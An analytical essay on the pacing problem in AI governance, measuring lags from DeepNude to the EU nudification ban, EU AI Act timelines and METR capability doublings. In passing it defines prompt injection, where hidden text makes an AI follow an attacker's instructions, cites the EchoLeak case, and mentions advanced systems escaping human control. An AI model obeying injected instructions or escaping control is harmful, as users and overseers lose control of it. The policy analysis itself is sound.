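# The pacing problem as a timing variable in AI governance scenarios

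## What the pacing problem is and what a scenario variable is

The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than laws, regulators and treaties respond. In June 2019, the makers of DeepNude, a program that used neural networks to turn photographs of clothed women into realistic fake nudes, took it offline after a public outcry, saying people were too likely to misuse it (BBC, *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down*). A European Union ban on such "nudification" tools began to apply on 2 December 2026, seven years and five months later (European Commission, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*).

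The tools multiplied in the meantime. Euronews (2026) listed mobile apps, specialised websites and Telegram bots among the places offering them. By early January 2026, Grok, the chatbot on X, was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, dozens of them involving children.

### Marchant's statement of the problem

The term "pacing problem" owes much of its popularity to Arizona State University, where the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics funded the Pacing Project. Gary Marchant, a law professor, ran the project with Braden Allenby, an engineer, and Joseph Herkert, an engineering ethicist. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight: The Pacing Problem* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) applied the term to biotechnology, nanotechnology, genetic testing, computer privacy and autonomous robots, among other fields.

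In his own chapter, Marchant argues that emerging technologies are developing ever faster while the legal mechanisms that might oversee them are becoming slower, because legislatures deadlock, agencies struggle to write and revise rules, and courts take years. As a result, he argues, some problems fall under obsolete regulation and others under no meaningful regulation.

His example of an obsolete rule concerns ozone. The US Congress tied its requirements for meeting the national ozone standard to the standard in force at the time and made no allowance for later changes. But the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically, and once the agency does so, enforcing the old requirements unaltered becomes absurd. Here, rule obsolescence means that a rule already in force no longer fits the thing it governs. DeepNude in 2019 was closer to having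 no oversight at all. Its makers withdrew it after an article on the technology news site Motherboard, and no regulator appears in the BBC's account.

Marchant compares the exponential growth of computing power (Moore's Law), and similar curves for DNA sequencing, the resolution of brain scans and the number of nanotechnology patents, with the speed of law. He documents that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to react over recent decades. The growth curves show that technology has advanced quickly, but they are a poor guide to how much time a legislature has. Chips may double in power several times without creating a new harm, while DeepNude, a program its makers admitted was modest, caused an international scandal within months of its launch. For planning, the time between a warning and a harm therefore matters more than the rate of technical growth.

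### Older versions of the idea

The idea is much older than the phrase. In 1922 the American sociologist William F. Ogburn proposed the hypothesis of cultural lag. He argued that material conditions such as machines, factories and forests usually change first, and that the customs, laws and institutions that adapt people to them change later, sometimes many years later. His most detailed test concerned industrial accidents. He estimated that American industry had needed workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers without a lawsuit, since some point between 1850 and 1870. The states had broadly adopted it by about 1915. For roughly half a century, injured workers mostly had to sue under a common law that protected their employers.

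The half-century depends on Ogburn's judgement of when the need began, and his critics objected to this kind of judgement. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the hypothesis fared, describes scholars attacking it as subjective while many others kept using it. Part of its appeal was that it let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing to measure something. The criticism applies equally to the pacing problem, because calling a law late means claiming that somebody needed it earlier, and that claim has to be argued for as well as dated.

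In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, shifted attention from the length of the delay to its consequences. His dilemma of control, which Genus and Stirling quote and discuss in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, holds that society can most easily steer a technology before anyone knows enough about its effects to justify steering it. By the time the effects are apparent, control "has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling add that the literature on responsible innovation often cites the dilemma but engages much less with the rest of Collingridge's argument. His contribution to the history of the pacing problem is the idea that delaying a rule also changes what it can still achieve.

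Larry Downes's 2009 book on what he called the Law of Disruption, quoted by the technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018), holds that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". AfNOG's *The Law of Disruption*, a 2004 workshop slide for network operators, had already credited a near-identical sentence to Downes and Mui. Downes and Marchant differ in a way that matters for forecasting. In Downes's version, law keeps changing at its usual pace while technology pulls ahead, so the gap would widen even if every institution worked as well as it ever had. Marchant believes that institutions have also slowed down, which leaves room for repairing them.

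The bioethicist Wendell Wallach, whom Technology Liberation Front also quotes, holds that "there has always been a pacing problem" and worries that the pace of change has now become much faster. If he is right, a lag is normal, and governments should worry about how long it is relative to the time available.

Writers on AI have adopted both the term and the concern. *The Moral Check* (2026) credits the "classical pacing problem" to Collingridge and Marchant and applies it to frontier AI, the most capable current models. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) extends it to embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and other machines. This extension is forward-looking, since the paper acknowledges that direct evidence of such systems in wide use remains limited.

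### Scenarios and their axes

Scenario planning is a family of methods for choosing policies when nobody can predict the future. A planner picks a few factors that are both important and uncertain, gives each a few possible values, and combines the values into distinct futures, or scenarios. Each of these factors is called a scenario variable, axis or parameter. The planner then tests each policy against every scenario to see where it works and where it fails. Scenario planning has long been used outside AI. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, cites the oil company Shell's energy scenarios and the UN climate panel's socio-economic pathways among the precedents for its own AI scenarios.

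Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, recommends the method for AI because prediction has served the field badly. In one long forecasting tournament, experienced forecasters and subject experts debated for months and still did not converge on the risk of extinction from AI. The group illustrates how axes combine by crossing two published sets of possibilities:

- The economist Antonin Korinek distinguished three timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks: business as usual, AGI in about twenty years, and AGI in about five.
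- The AI company Anthropic distinguished three degrees of difficulty in making AI safe: optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic.

Combining two variables with three values each gives nine scenarios. Considering the variables together can reverse conclusions drawn from one alone. AGI in twenty years may seem preferable to AGI in five if a planner considers only the timeline, because it leaves longer to prepare. But the shorter timeline might be better if safety turns out to be easy and advanced AI is therefore likely to do good.

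The number of combinations grows quickly as factors are added. Convergence Analysis describes a study by Hua and Belfield of how well EU competition law would work under different AI futures. Its factors allow 486 combinations, so the two researchers examined most of the factors separately. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with 47 possible values in total, which produce 15,116,544 scenarios, and then used expert forecasts and a computational method to reduce these to four. Planners therefore have to limit the number of axes they use. A factor without its own axis is either held constant or included implicitly in another factor.

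Published AI scenarios often spend their axes on how strongly governments control AI and on how the great powers treat one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets out four trajectories that differ on both counts:

- a coordinated global halt to dangerous AI development;
- a US national project that leads to American dominance;
- continued private development with little government intervention;
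- a standoff in which states keep AI at safe levels by threatening to interfere with one another's projects.

In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal asked foreign policy experts how AI capabilities and the governance structures around them would affect the global order, and plotted the answers across four possible worlds. In Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, one dimension of the matrix is whether China is racing to build the most advanced models or concentrating on putting AI to use.

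Other scenario sets use different variables. The OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich countries, built four scenarios around two possible priorities for global governance, one being safety and responsibility and the other inclusion and access. The Centre for Future Generations arranged five scenarios by the speed of AI progress and by how few organisations control the leading systems. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses six critical uncertainties to derive five futures, which run from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off".

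Neither the OECD's two dimensions nor the Centre's include the date at which rules take effect, but timing still enters scenario work indirectly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* predicts that, on the current trajectory, companies will develop advanced AI before they can protect it against theft by hostile states. This is a claim about the order of two events, and the danger would shrink if the order were reversed. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* finds that regulatory processes are too slow for the change ahead in all of its scenarios. That finding may be robust, but it may also reflect an assumption about the speed of government that the scenarios seem never to have varied.

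Kilian and colleagues come closest to treating timing directly. One of their 14 factors is the international governance bodies "in place when advanced AI is developed". Because the factor covers only bodies that exist at that moment, a powerful agency that opened a year later would count the same as no agency, although the two worlds might differ greatly in what could still be repaired.

Surveys can also merge the two questions. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a policy Delphi, a survey that collects expert opinion in successive rounds, on the future of European AI governance. Most of the experts thought it highly desirable, but considerably less probable, that robust instruments of global AI governance would be established by the end of the decade. Those who doubt it may expect strong treaties in the 2030s, weak ones by 2030, or none ever. Each expectation would call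 for a different policy now.

### Giving the arrival date its own axis

This raises the question of what changes if the date AI governance arrives varies independently of its strength. Answering it requires four terms, and the European ban on nudification tools can illustrate each one.

Governance lag is the time between a stated starting event and a stated governance event. The lag from DeepNude's withdrawal to the day the EU ban on sexualized deepfakes began to apply is seven years and five months. But UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, relaying Politico, reports that outrage over Grok prompted the ban, and the lag from the flood of Grok images in early January 2026 is about eleven months. Both figures are correct, but the first suggests a slow legal system and the second a fairly quick one, so a lag needs a named start and end. It also has stages, since governments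 must notice a problem, agree on a rule and then make the rule work.

Arrival time is the date governance starts to constrain behaviour, not the date a government announces or signs it. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU remained accessible, according to a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by UA.News. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the national regulators that the EU's AI Act requires, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary. A first-day count is weak evidence of how the ban will work in a year. The Commission also immediately sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, through which users find such tools. Still, for much of this market the arrival time evidently falls after 2 December 2026.

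Governance strength is how much a rule constrains behavior once it is fully working. It depends on the rule's scope, whether it is binding and how seriously authorities enforce it. The ban is strong on paper because it forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use these systems in the EU, and violations can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. Strength does not depend on timing, so a strong rule can still arrive late.

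The intervention window is the period during which governance of a given strength can still prevent or reverse a particular harm. It ends at the point of no return. Governance is adequate if it is strong enough to prevent the harm when put in place in time. DeepNude had several windows of very different lengths. Its makers said they had greatly underestimated demand, as *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) reported, and the BBC noted that copies already downloaded would still work. By the summer of 2019 it was too late to keep the program out of circulation, because no later ban could recall those copies. In December 2026 it was still possible to make its successors harder to find in app stores and search results.

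## How a governance lag is defined and measured

*Quantifying the Governance Lag* (Wedd, 2026) gives two figures for how long the United States took to respond to the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008, depending on what counts as the response. The lag is 22 months if the response is the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform of financial regulation, which Congress enacted in July 2010. It is 82 months if the response is the Volcker Rule, the part of that act that restricts banks from speculating with their own money, which followed in July 2015.

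### Starting and stopping the clock

For AI, the clock could plausibly start at any of these events:

- a capability shown, when researchers demonstrate that a system can do something new;
- a product released, when the public can use it;
- a harm documented, when somebody records that the system has failed or hurt people;
- alarm among policymakers, when officials or legislators begin to treat the matter as urgent.

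A governance lag can be counted from different events, which may be years apart. Prompt injection is an attack in which text hidden in an email or web page makes an AI model follow the attacker's instructions. Wedd dates its first documentation to September 2022. By March 2026, more than 40 months later, no jurisdiction had enacted and enforced a law that specifically required developers to protect against it. EchoLeak, the first documented prompt injection attack that worked on a product in real use without a click from the victim, dates from January 2025. Counted from EchoLeak, the lag in March 2026 was 14 months.

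Each starting point implies a view about what a government should have noticed. Starting from a capability assumes that officials could have foreseen the harm from a demonstration, which is a demanding standard because many demonstrations lead to nothing that needs a law. Starting from a documented harm is easier to defend, but it hides successful prevention, because a rule that arrives before anyone gets hurt has a negative lag, or no defined lag if the harm never happens. Starting from alarm among policymakers measures only how fast a government works once it wants to act. The eleven months between the flood of Grok images and the EU's ban on nudification tools are a lag of this kind.

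Public dates also tend to be later than the events they record. Wedd points out that companies usually discover weaknesses in their own systems months before anyone publishes them, so lags calculated from public records are too short. Similarly, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as observing that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than their public ones. A regulator who measures the lag from a product launch may start months after the developer first had the capability.

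The end of the lag is just as unsettled. A law normally has five dates: when an authority proposes it, when the legislature enacts it, when it enters into force and becomes part of the law, when its duties start to apply to companies, and when an authority first enforces it. Legislatures often set application well after entry into force so that companies can prepare. Arrival time is usually near the last two dates, but it is hard to observe. An official journal gives the date of enactment, but nobody publishes the day on which companies began to take a law seriously. That day can come before application if companies redesign their products in anticipation.

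Governments have an interest in declaring a governance lag over early. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Shaoshan Liu's paper on robots and other embodied AI, defines a lag as ending only with a substantive response. A government can respond by changing a duty that it can enforce, starting a formal review of regulation or competition, releasing money set aside for adjustment, or getting practical help to the people affected. Announcements and early consultations do not count, so a summit declaration would not end a lag, and a bare legislative proposal probably would not either.

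Liu's test is still generous in one respect, because a government ends its lag by opening a formal review, even if the review concludes two years later that nothing needs to change. The lag therefore ends when an institution starts to act in earnest, which can be well before arrival time.

### The parts of a lag

Splitting a lag into parts shows how long each stage took. Recognition lag runs from the starting event until a government notices that it has a problem to solve. Decision lag runs from then until it agrees on a rule, and implementation lag runs from the agreement until the rule works.

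Economists divide the delays in economic policy similarly. In a 1948 article on economic stability, Milton Friedman separated the delay between the need for action and its recognition, the delay between recognition and action, and the delay between action and its effects. Economists commonly call the first two the inside lag, because the time passes inside the government, and the last the outside lag, because it passes in the economy. A central bank has a fairly short inside lag, since a committee can raise interest rates in an afternoon, and a long outside lag, since firms and households take months to change their spending. For a tax cut the reverse is usually true, since the legislature may debate it for a year but people start to spend the money soon after they get it.

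AI legislation can be slow on both counts. Legislators need years to agree, and then companies, standards bodies and new regulators need more time to make the rule work. Friedman's main worry, that a measure against a recession would take effect after the recession ended and make the next boom worse, also applies to AI. Legislators could draft a rule for one generation of systems that begins to apply two generations later.

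The parallel is weaker on measurement. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research determines the months in which American recessions begin and end, but no such committee determines when a society began to need a rule on AI. The recognition lag depends on that date, so it is the part that analysts can measure least well.

Liu divides the same events differently, into three lags. Observational lag is the time until a technology's deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag is the time between a verified signal and the start of a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time until support reaches the workers or regions that the change has hurt.

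The first of these can last a long time. In a warehouse, for example, autonomous robots may take over the transport of goods while workers go on picking, packing and checking quality. Employment statistics still record the same people in the same jobs, although their tasks, hours and pace have changed. The usual robot statistics add little, because they count industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees and do not show which tasks the robots took over or whether general AI models control them. If the lag is measured from deployment, it has already begun in such a warehouse, and no government office would know.

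Observational lag is close to recognition lag, and institutional lag covers much of what decision lag does. Distributive lag has no real counterpart in the other scheme, since a rule can work as intended while the people it should help are still waiting for money. Liu also warns that the lags need not occur in order. Wage pressure can build even when a government sees deployment clearly, and institutions can stay badly matched to a change they have good data on.

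Perhaps the most useful point in Liu's scheme is that measuring a lag in months is not enough. Suppose a regulator answers every report within six months, but companies report only a tenth of their deployments. The regulator's nominal lag is six months, but nine deployments in ten never get a response. Liu therefore wants analysts to state, alongside any interval, the share of deployments that standardised disclosure covers.

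### The Governance Lag Index

Wedd has tried to turn the lag into a single number. The Governance Lag Index uses four dates for each failure: its first documentation in a peer-reviewed publication or a standard vulnerability database (T_doc), the first non-binding framework that addresses it (T_framework), the enactment of a law (T_enact), and the date from which a regulator can levy fines or halt deployment (T_enforce). The index is

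GLI = (T_framework − T_doc) + (T_enact − T_framework) + (T_enforce − T_enact).

The two middle dates cancel when the three intervals are added, so the formula reduces to T_enforce − T_doc. A government that published guidance after a month would get the same score as one that waited six years if both reached enforcement on the same day. Adding the intervals therefore loses information that they provide separately.

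Wedd compares five cases:

| Case | Start and end of the count | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island accident, March 1979, to a reactor shutdown, July 1979 | about 4 months |
| Aviation | First Boeing 737 MAX crash, October 2018, to worldwide grounding, March 2019 | about 4.5 months |
| Finance | Lehman collapse, September 2008, to the Volcker Rule, July 2015 | about 82 months |
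| Medicines | Trial data on the painkiller Vioxx, 2000, to a drug safety law, September 2007 | about 7 years |
| AI | Documentation of prompt injection, September 2022, to a specific law in force | over 40 months in March 2026, still running |

Wedd concludes from these that the lag for AI significantly exceeds the precedents, but the table does not support this. At forty months, the AI lag is far longer than the lags in aviation and nuclear power, but about half the lags in finance and medicines. The AI lag is still growing, so the conclusion may come true later.

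A deeper problem with the comparison is that it measures the lags between different kinds of events. The nuclear and aviation lags start at an accident, while the AI lag starts at a research paper. For Three Mile Island, Wedd lists the Kemeny Commission report as the documentation, but it appeared in October 1979, three months after the shutdown that ends the lag, so applying the formula strictly gives a lag of minus three months. The aviation and nuclear lags end when regulators issue an urgent order under powers they already had, whereas the AI lag can end only with a new statute that specifically requires protection against one kind of attack. Measuring the AI lag from EchoLeak to any binding order would be closer to the aviation case.

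Five cases is also a small sample, and the four older ones are all well-known disasters or scandals that led to action. A failure that no government ever acted on has no end date and would be easy to leave out. Wedd rightly presents the index as a proposal that still needs validation. The four dates are still worth collecting for AI harms if analysts keep them separate and define them consistently.

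### The EU AI Act on two clocks

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and many of its heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, for example in hiring, education or credit decisions, or because it is part of a product that already has its own safety rules, such as a medical device. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while EU legislators were still working on the text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

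The 2024 text of the Act set August 2026 as the date for high-risk uses and August 2027 for high-risk products. In 2026 an EU law called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as Liu's paper also records. The table gives the time from the proposal and from ChatGPT's release to each date, rounded to the nearest month.

| Event | Date | Months from proposal | Months from ChatGPT |
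|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | 0 | −19 |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 | 20 |
| Rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 | 32 |
| High-risk uses, original date | August 2026 | 63 | 44 |
| High-risk uses, new date | December 2027 | 79 | 60 |
| High-risk products, original date | August 2027 | 75 | 56 |
| High-risk products, new date | August 2028 | 87 | 68 |

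The measured lag for this one law thus ranges from 20 months to more than seven years. Part of the spread arises because the Act's rules have separate dates. The rest comes from the choice of start date, and the better choice differs from rule to rule.

April 2021 is a poor starting date for the general-purpose models that power chatbots, because the original proposal had no provisions for them. Legislators drafted a separate chapter only after ChatGPT had become popular. The 32-month lag from ChatGPT's release is a fairer figure, if a product release is the right kind of start. The lag is longer when measured from a capability. OpenAI described GPT-3, a forerunner of the model in ChatGPT, in May 2020, about 62 months before the rules applied.

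For high-risk uses, by contrast, ChatGPT is nearly irrelevant, because employers and banks were already using software to sort applicants before it appeared. It is more natural to count the 79 months from the proposal, though that still leaves out the time the EU took to recognise the problem before 2021.

The Act can therefore be both early and late. It was early because the Commission had proposed a general AI law 19 months before most people had used a chatbot. This head start probably shortened the response to ChatGPT, since legislators could add a chapter to a draft already in negotiation. It also meant that they were rewriting the text before it became law, so a rule can start to become outdated during the decision lag. The Act is late for a job applicant whom a flawed program rejects in 2026, because the duties on that program do not yet apply.

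Dividing the Act into stages also shows that the recent delay arose in implementation. The decision lag, from proposal to entry into force, was 39 months. For high-risk uses, the 2024 text planned an implementation lag of 24 months, which the Omnibus lengthened to 40, about as long as the decision lag. The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies would use to demonstrate compliance were not ready, a problem that more negotiators or faster votes in 2023 would not have solved.

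The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have applied, as The National Law Review reported that month. Anyone who took the official date as the arrival time during the previous two years would have been wrong by 16 months. The same amendment also banned nudification tools, and that ban began to apply about four months later. The EU thus lengthened one implementation lag while keeping another very short, which suggests that the length of this stage depends heavily on the rule. A ban on a narrow class of products needs much less preparation than a set of engineering duties for hiring software.

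A rule can apply before regulators can enforce it. Under the 2024 text of the EU AI Act, the duties of general-purpose model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026. Providers also had another two years to bring models already on the market in August 2025 into compliance. For those older models, the relevant lag from ChatGPT's release is 56 months rather than 32.

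### Counting the lag in doublings

Measuring an AI governance lag in months can be misleading, because the technology may change much more in one month than it did in a month a few years earlier. Another way to measure the lag is by how much AI capability advances during it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, provides the usual measure. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The time horizon is the point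 where the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

If the time horizon doubles every D months, a lag of L months spans L/D doublings. The appropriate value of D depends on the period. The time horizon doubled about every seven months across models from 2019 to early 2025, and about every 3.5 months in a fit to models released from 2024 onwards. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, gives four months.

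| Lag | Months | Doublings at 7 months | At 4 months | At 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omnibus delay for high-risk uses | 16 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| A two-year legislative process | 24 | 3.4 | 6.0 | 6.9 |
| ChatGPT to the general-purpose rules | 32 | 4.6 | 8.0 | 9.1 |
| ChatGPT to the duties for high-risk uses | 60 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 17.1 |

The columns differ more than they appear to, because each doubling builds on the ones before it. If the best software can manage one-hour tasks when legislators begin a two-year process, by the end it can manage tasks of about 11 hours on the seven-month trend and about 116 hours, nearly three working weeks, on the 3.5-month trend. The Omnibus delay alone spans four doublings at the four-month pace, a sixteenfold increase in task length. The last row runs to December 2027, so it assumes that the trends hold for another year.

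The pace can also change while a law is in preparation. If the doubling time halves from 7 to 3.5 months midway through a 24-month process, the first year contains 1.7 doublings and the second 3.4, for a total of 5.1. Legislators who planned for the original pace would have expected 3.4. The lag is still 24 months, but it contains about 50% more doublings than they planned for.

Recent evidence suggests that AI progress may be accelerating. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks working with data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they say 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the growth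 rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the present acceleration in AI progress comes from the use of AI in the research itself, though the uncertainty is wide. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the estimate is right, the pace could rise further as the models improve. METR saw no strong evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work.

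If progress speeds up by a factor of s, a lag of L months is equivalent to sL months at the old pace. At METR's central estimate, Anthropic now makes as much progress during a 24-month legislative process as it previously made in 48 months. The values that METR would not find surprising give between 31 and 72 months. Halving the 3.5-month doubling time to 1.75 months would assume that the benchmark index and the time horizon speed up together, and that one company's pace holds for the whole field. Neither assumption has much support yet.

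The reliability of the assessment is disputed. Anthropic had the right to redact the public version and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much" and the frustration of critics who already doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on. According to Infobae, METR itself cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate real improvement. METR also cautions that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the present pace look faster by comparison.

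However, the result surprised close observers. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. For governance, their surprise may matter more than the exact figure. A legislature that decides a law will apply in three years is relying, knowingly or not, on a forecast of the pace of AI, and specialists recently got that forecast wrong by a good margin over a single year.

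### What a doubling leaves out

The time horizon measures task difficulty, and METR warns that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can work alone for two hours or do everything a person does in two hours. The tasks are self-contained, with clear criteria that a computer can check, and the human times come from people with little background knowledge of the project. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the result as a whole than when a program scores it.

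Measurement also gets harder as the horizon grows. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only 5 of those 31. By May, METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable. In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) explains that horizons of months or years are even harder to interpret because most projects of that length involve collaboration and the tasks do not. So nobody could use the tests of early 2026 to check the far end of the trend line in the table above, with its 15 or 17 doublings.

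METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker at work that required judgement. METR asked the models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

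In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can finish in real research work are far shorter than benchmarks imply. He finds that OpenAI's internal task horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, a count of doublings overstates how much the technology in actual use changes during a legal lag. The count would still describe progress in the areas where AI is improving fastest, including software and cybersecurity, where some of the serious risks lie.

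METR takes at least one to two weeks to test a model and may publish the results much later. At one point in 2026, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no time horizon. A government that waits for these figures adds the delay to its recognition lag.

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk, because harm also depends on who has access to a system, what safeguards it has and whether anybody wants to misuse it, and none of these doubles at a regular rate. Many dangers also arise only once a model crosses a capability threshold. A model may go through six doublings without acquiring any ability that a given rule was meant to control, or it may acquire one within the first. The number of doublings does indicate how different systems will be, by the time a rule applies, from the ones its drafters had in mind, so a high number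 suggests that the rule may be obsolete.

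## Does law have to lag behind technology?

Measuring a lag does not show that anyone could have avoided it. Many writers on the pacing problem make the stronger claim that law is bound to fall behind technology and that the distance will keep growing. Their argument has four steps:

1. Technology changes at an accelerating rate.
2. Legislatures, agencies and courts keep to their old pace, or slow down.
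3. The gap between technology and law therefore grows.
4. Governments that carry on as usual will therefore fail to control the risks of new technology.

### Testing the four steps

The premise that technology is accelerating fits AI well, since the time horizon of AI models has doubled faster since 2024 than before. The premise is harder to judge for technology in general, because most inventions require no legal change. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007), a study of legal change from the railways to the internet, gives the example of the electric can opener, which is quicker than a manual one but requires no new rule. Legal problems arise when an invention lets people do something previously impossible.

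Much of the evidence that institutions have slowed down comes from the United States. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) draws on research on the "ossification" of US regulation. Agencies face so many procedures, analyses and legal challenges when making a rule that they often leave old rules alone and issue informal guidance instead. Bills in Congress can also fail at many points.

Yet legislatures sometimes move fast. *Future-Proofing Law* (Chander, 2017) describes how five American states legalised delivery robots on pavements in a single year after lobbying by the start-up Starship Technologies. In 2018 California quickly passed a privacy law because a property developer was backing a ballot initiative for a stricter one. In both cases somebody well organised wanted a law or had created a deadline for one. Legislatures are probably slowest when a rule would cost an organised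 industry money and nothing forces a vote, as is the case with many AI proposals.

The pace of institutions isn't fixed either. McGinnis, in *Comments on Draft 2013 Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs*, notes that regulatory agencies were themselves a response to faster technological change. Legislators in the industrial era lacked the information to deal with new problems, so Congress handed the details to specialists, although that redesign took decades.

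Exponential growth in capability does not necessarily widen the gap between technology and law. If capability doubles every D months and a rule suits the technology as it stood L months earlier, current technology is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the systems the rule suits. This ratio rises only if the doubling time shortens, as it has for AI, or if lawmaking takes longer, as Marchant believes it does. The absolute difference in capability grows even if the ratio stays constant, and it may be the better guide to danger, but nobody has shown whether harm depends on the ratio or the difference.

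Even a growing gap between law and technology need not end in failure. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law scholar Edward Parson reviews about forty years of experience and finds that regulators usually acted late but did catch up. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before manufacturers had to clean them up. Estimated annual US deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired power plants fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010 as controls tightened. Parson counts catching up as success only if nothing collapses or suffers irreversible damage in the meantime.

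### Knowledge against control

The Collingridge dilemma explains why regulators often act late. To manage a risk, a government needs knowledge of what the harm is, what causes it and which measures would reduce it. It also needs control, meaning the technical means, legal authority and political support to impose them.

Engineers can still change the design of a prototype, and few people defend it. But its effects become visible only after companies have built products around it and people have changed their habits to suit. By then, owners, workers and customers have an interest in keeping the technology as it is. A government therefore risks regulating the wrong thing if it acts early and losing the political fight if it acts late. Regulation fails completely only if the government loses the ability to control the technology before it knows enough to act.

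Parson finds that this depends heavily on the kind of risk:

| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar mechanism of harm | Good | Contested at first, usually sufficient later | Most air pollution |
| Complex systems with precaution built in | Weak | Strong | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
| Risks from research itself | Very weak | Very strong | Early genetic engineering experiments |
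| Newly discovered mechanism of harm | Arrives late | Weakened by established users | Chemicals that deplete the ozone layer |
| Harm that depends on how people use a technology | Weak until use spreads | Dispersed | Smartphones |
| Loosely defined technology | Weak, because uses vary so much | Hard to aim | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology |

Nuclear power is the most instructive of these cases. Collingridge thought it the clearest example of his dilemma, and Parson agrees that engineers could not calculate its risks reliably. But a few competent organisations ran the plants, almost everyone accepted that they needed strict rules, and designers could add several independent layers of safety. Rough precaution therefore worked without precise knowledge, though it may have been excessive. If strict nuclear rules keep coal plants running, the resulting deaths are among the harms of those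 rules.

Better knowledge does not guarantee action either. Scientists have known the basic mechanism of climate change for more than a century. Parson also cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how large a catch is sustainable. Political pressure leads officials to choose optimistic estimates, so fleets catch too much even under laws meant to restrain them.

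AI belongs in several rows of the table. Fraud with a cloned voice is a new method for an old crime, and police and courts understand the harm. They have no such experience with the risk that an advanced system escapes human control. Debating both as "AI regulation" is likely to produce rules that are too broad for one and too weak for the other.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped prepare, calls the AI version of this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve within months, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

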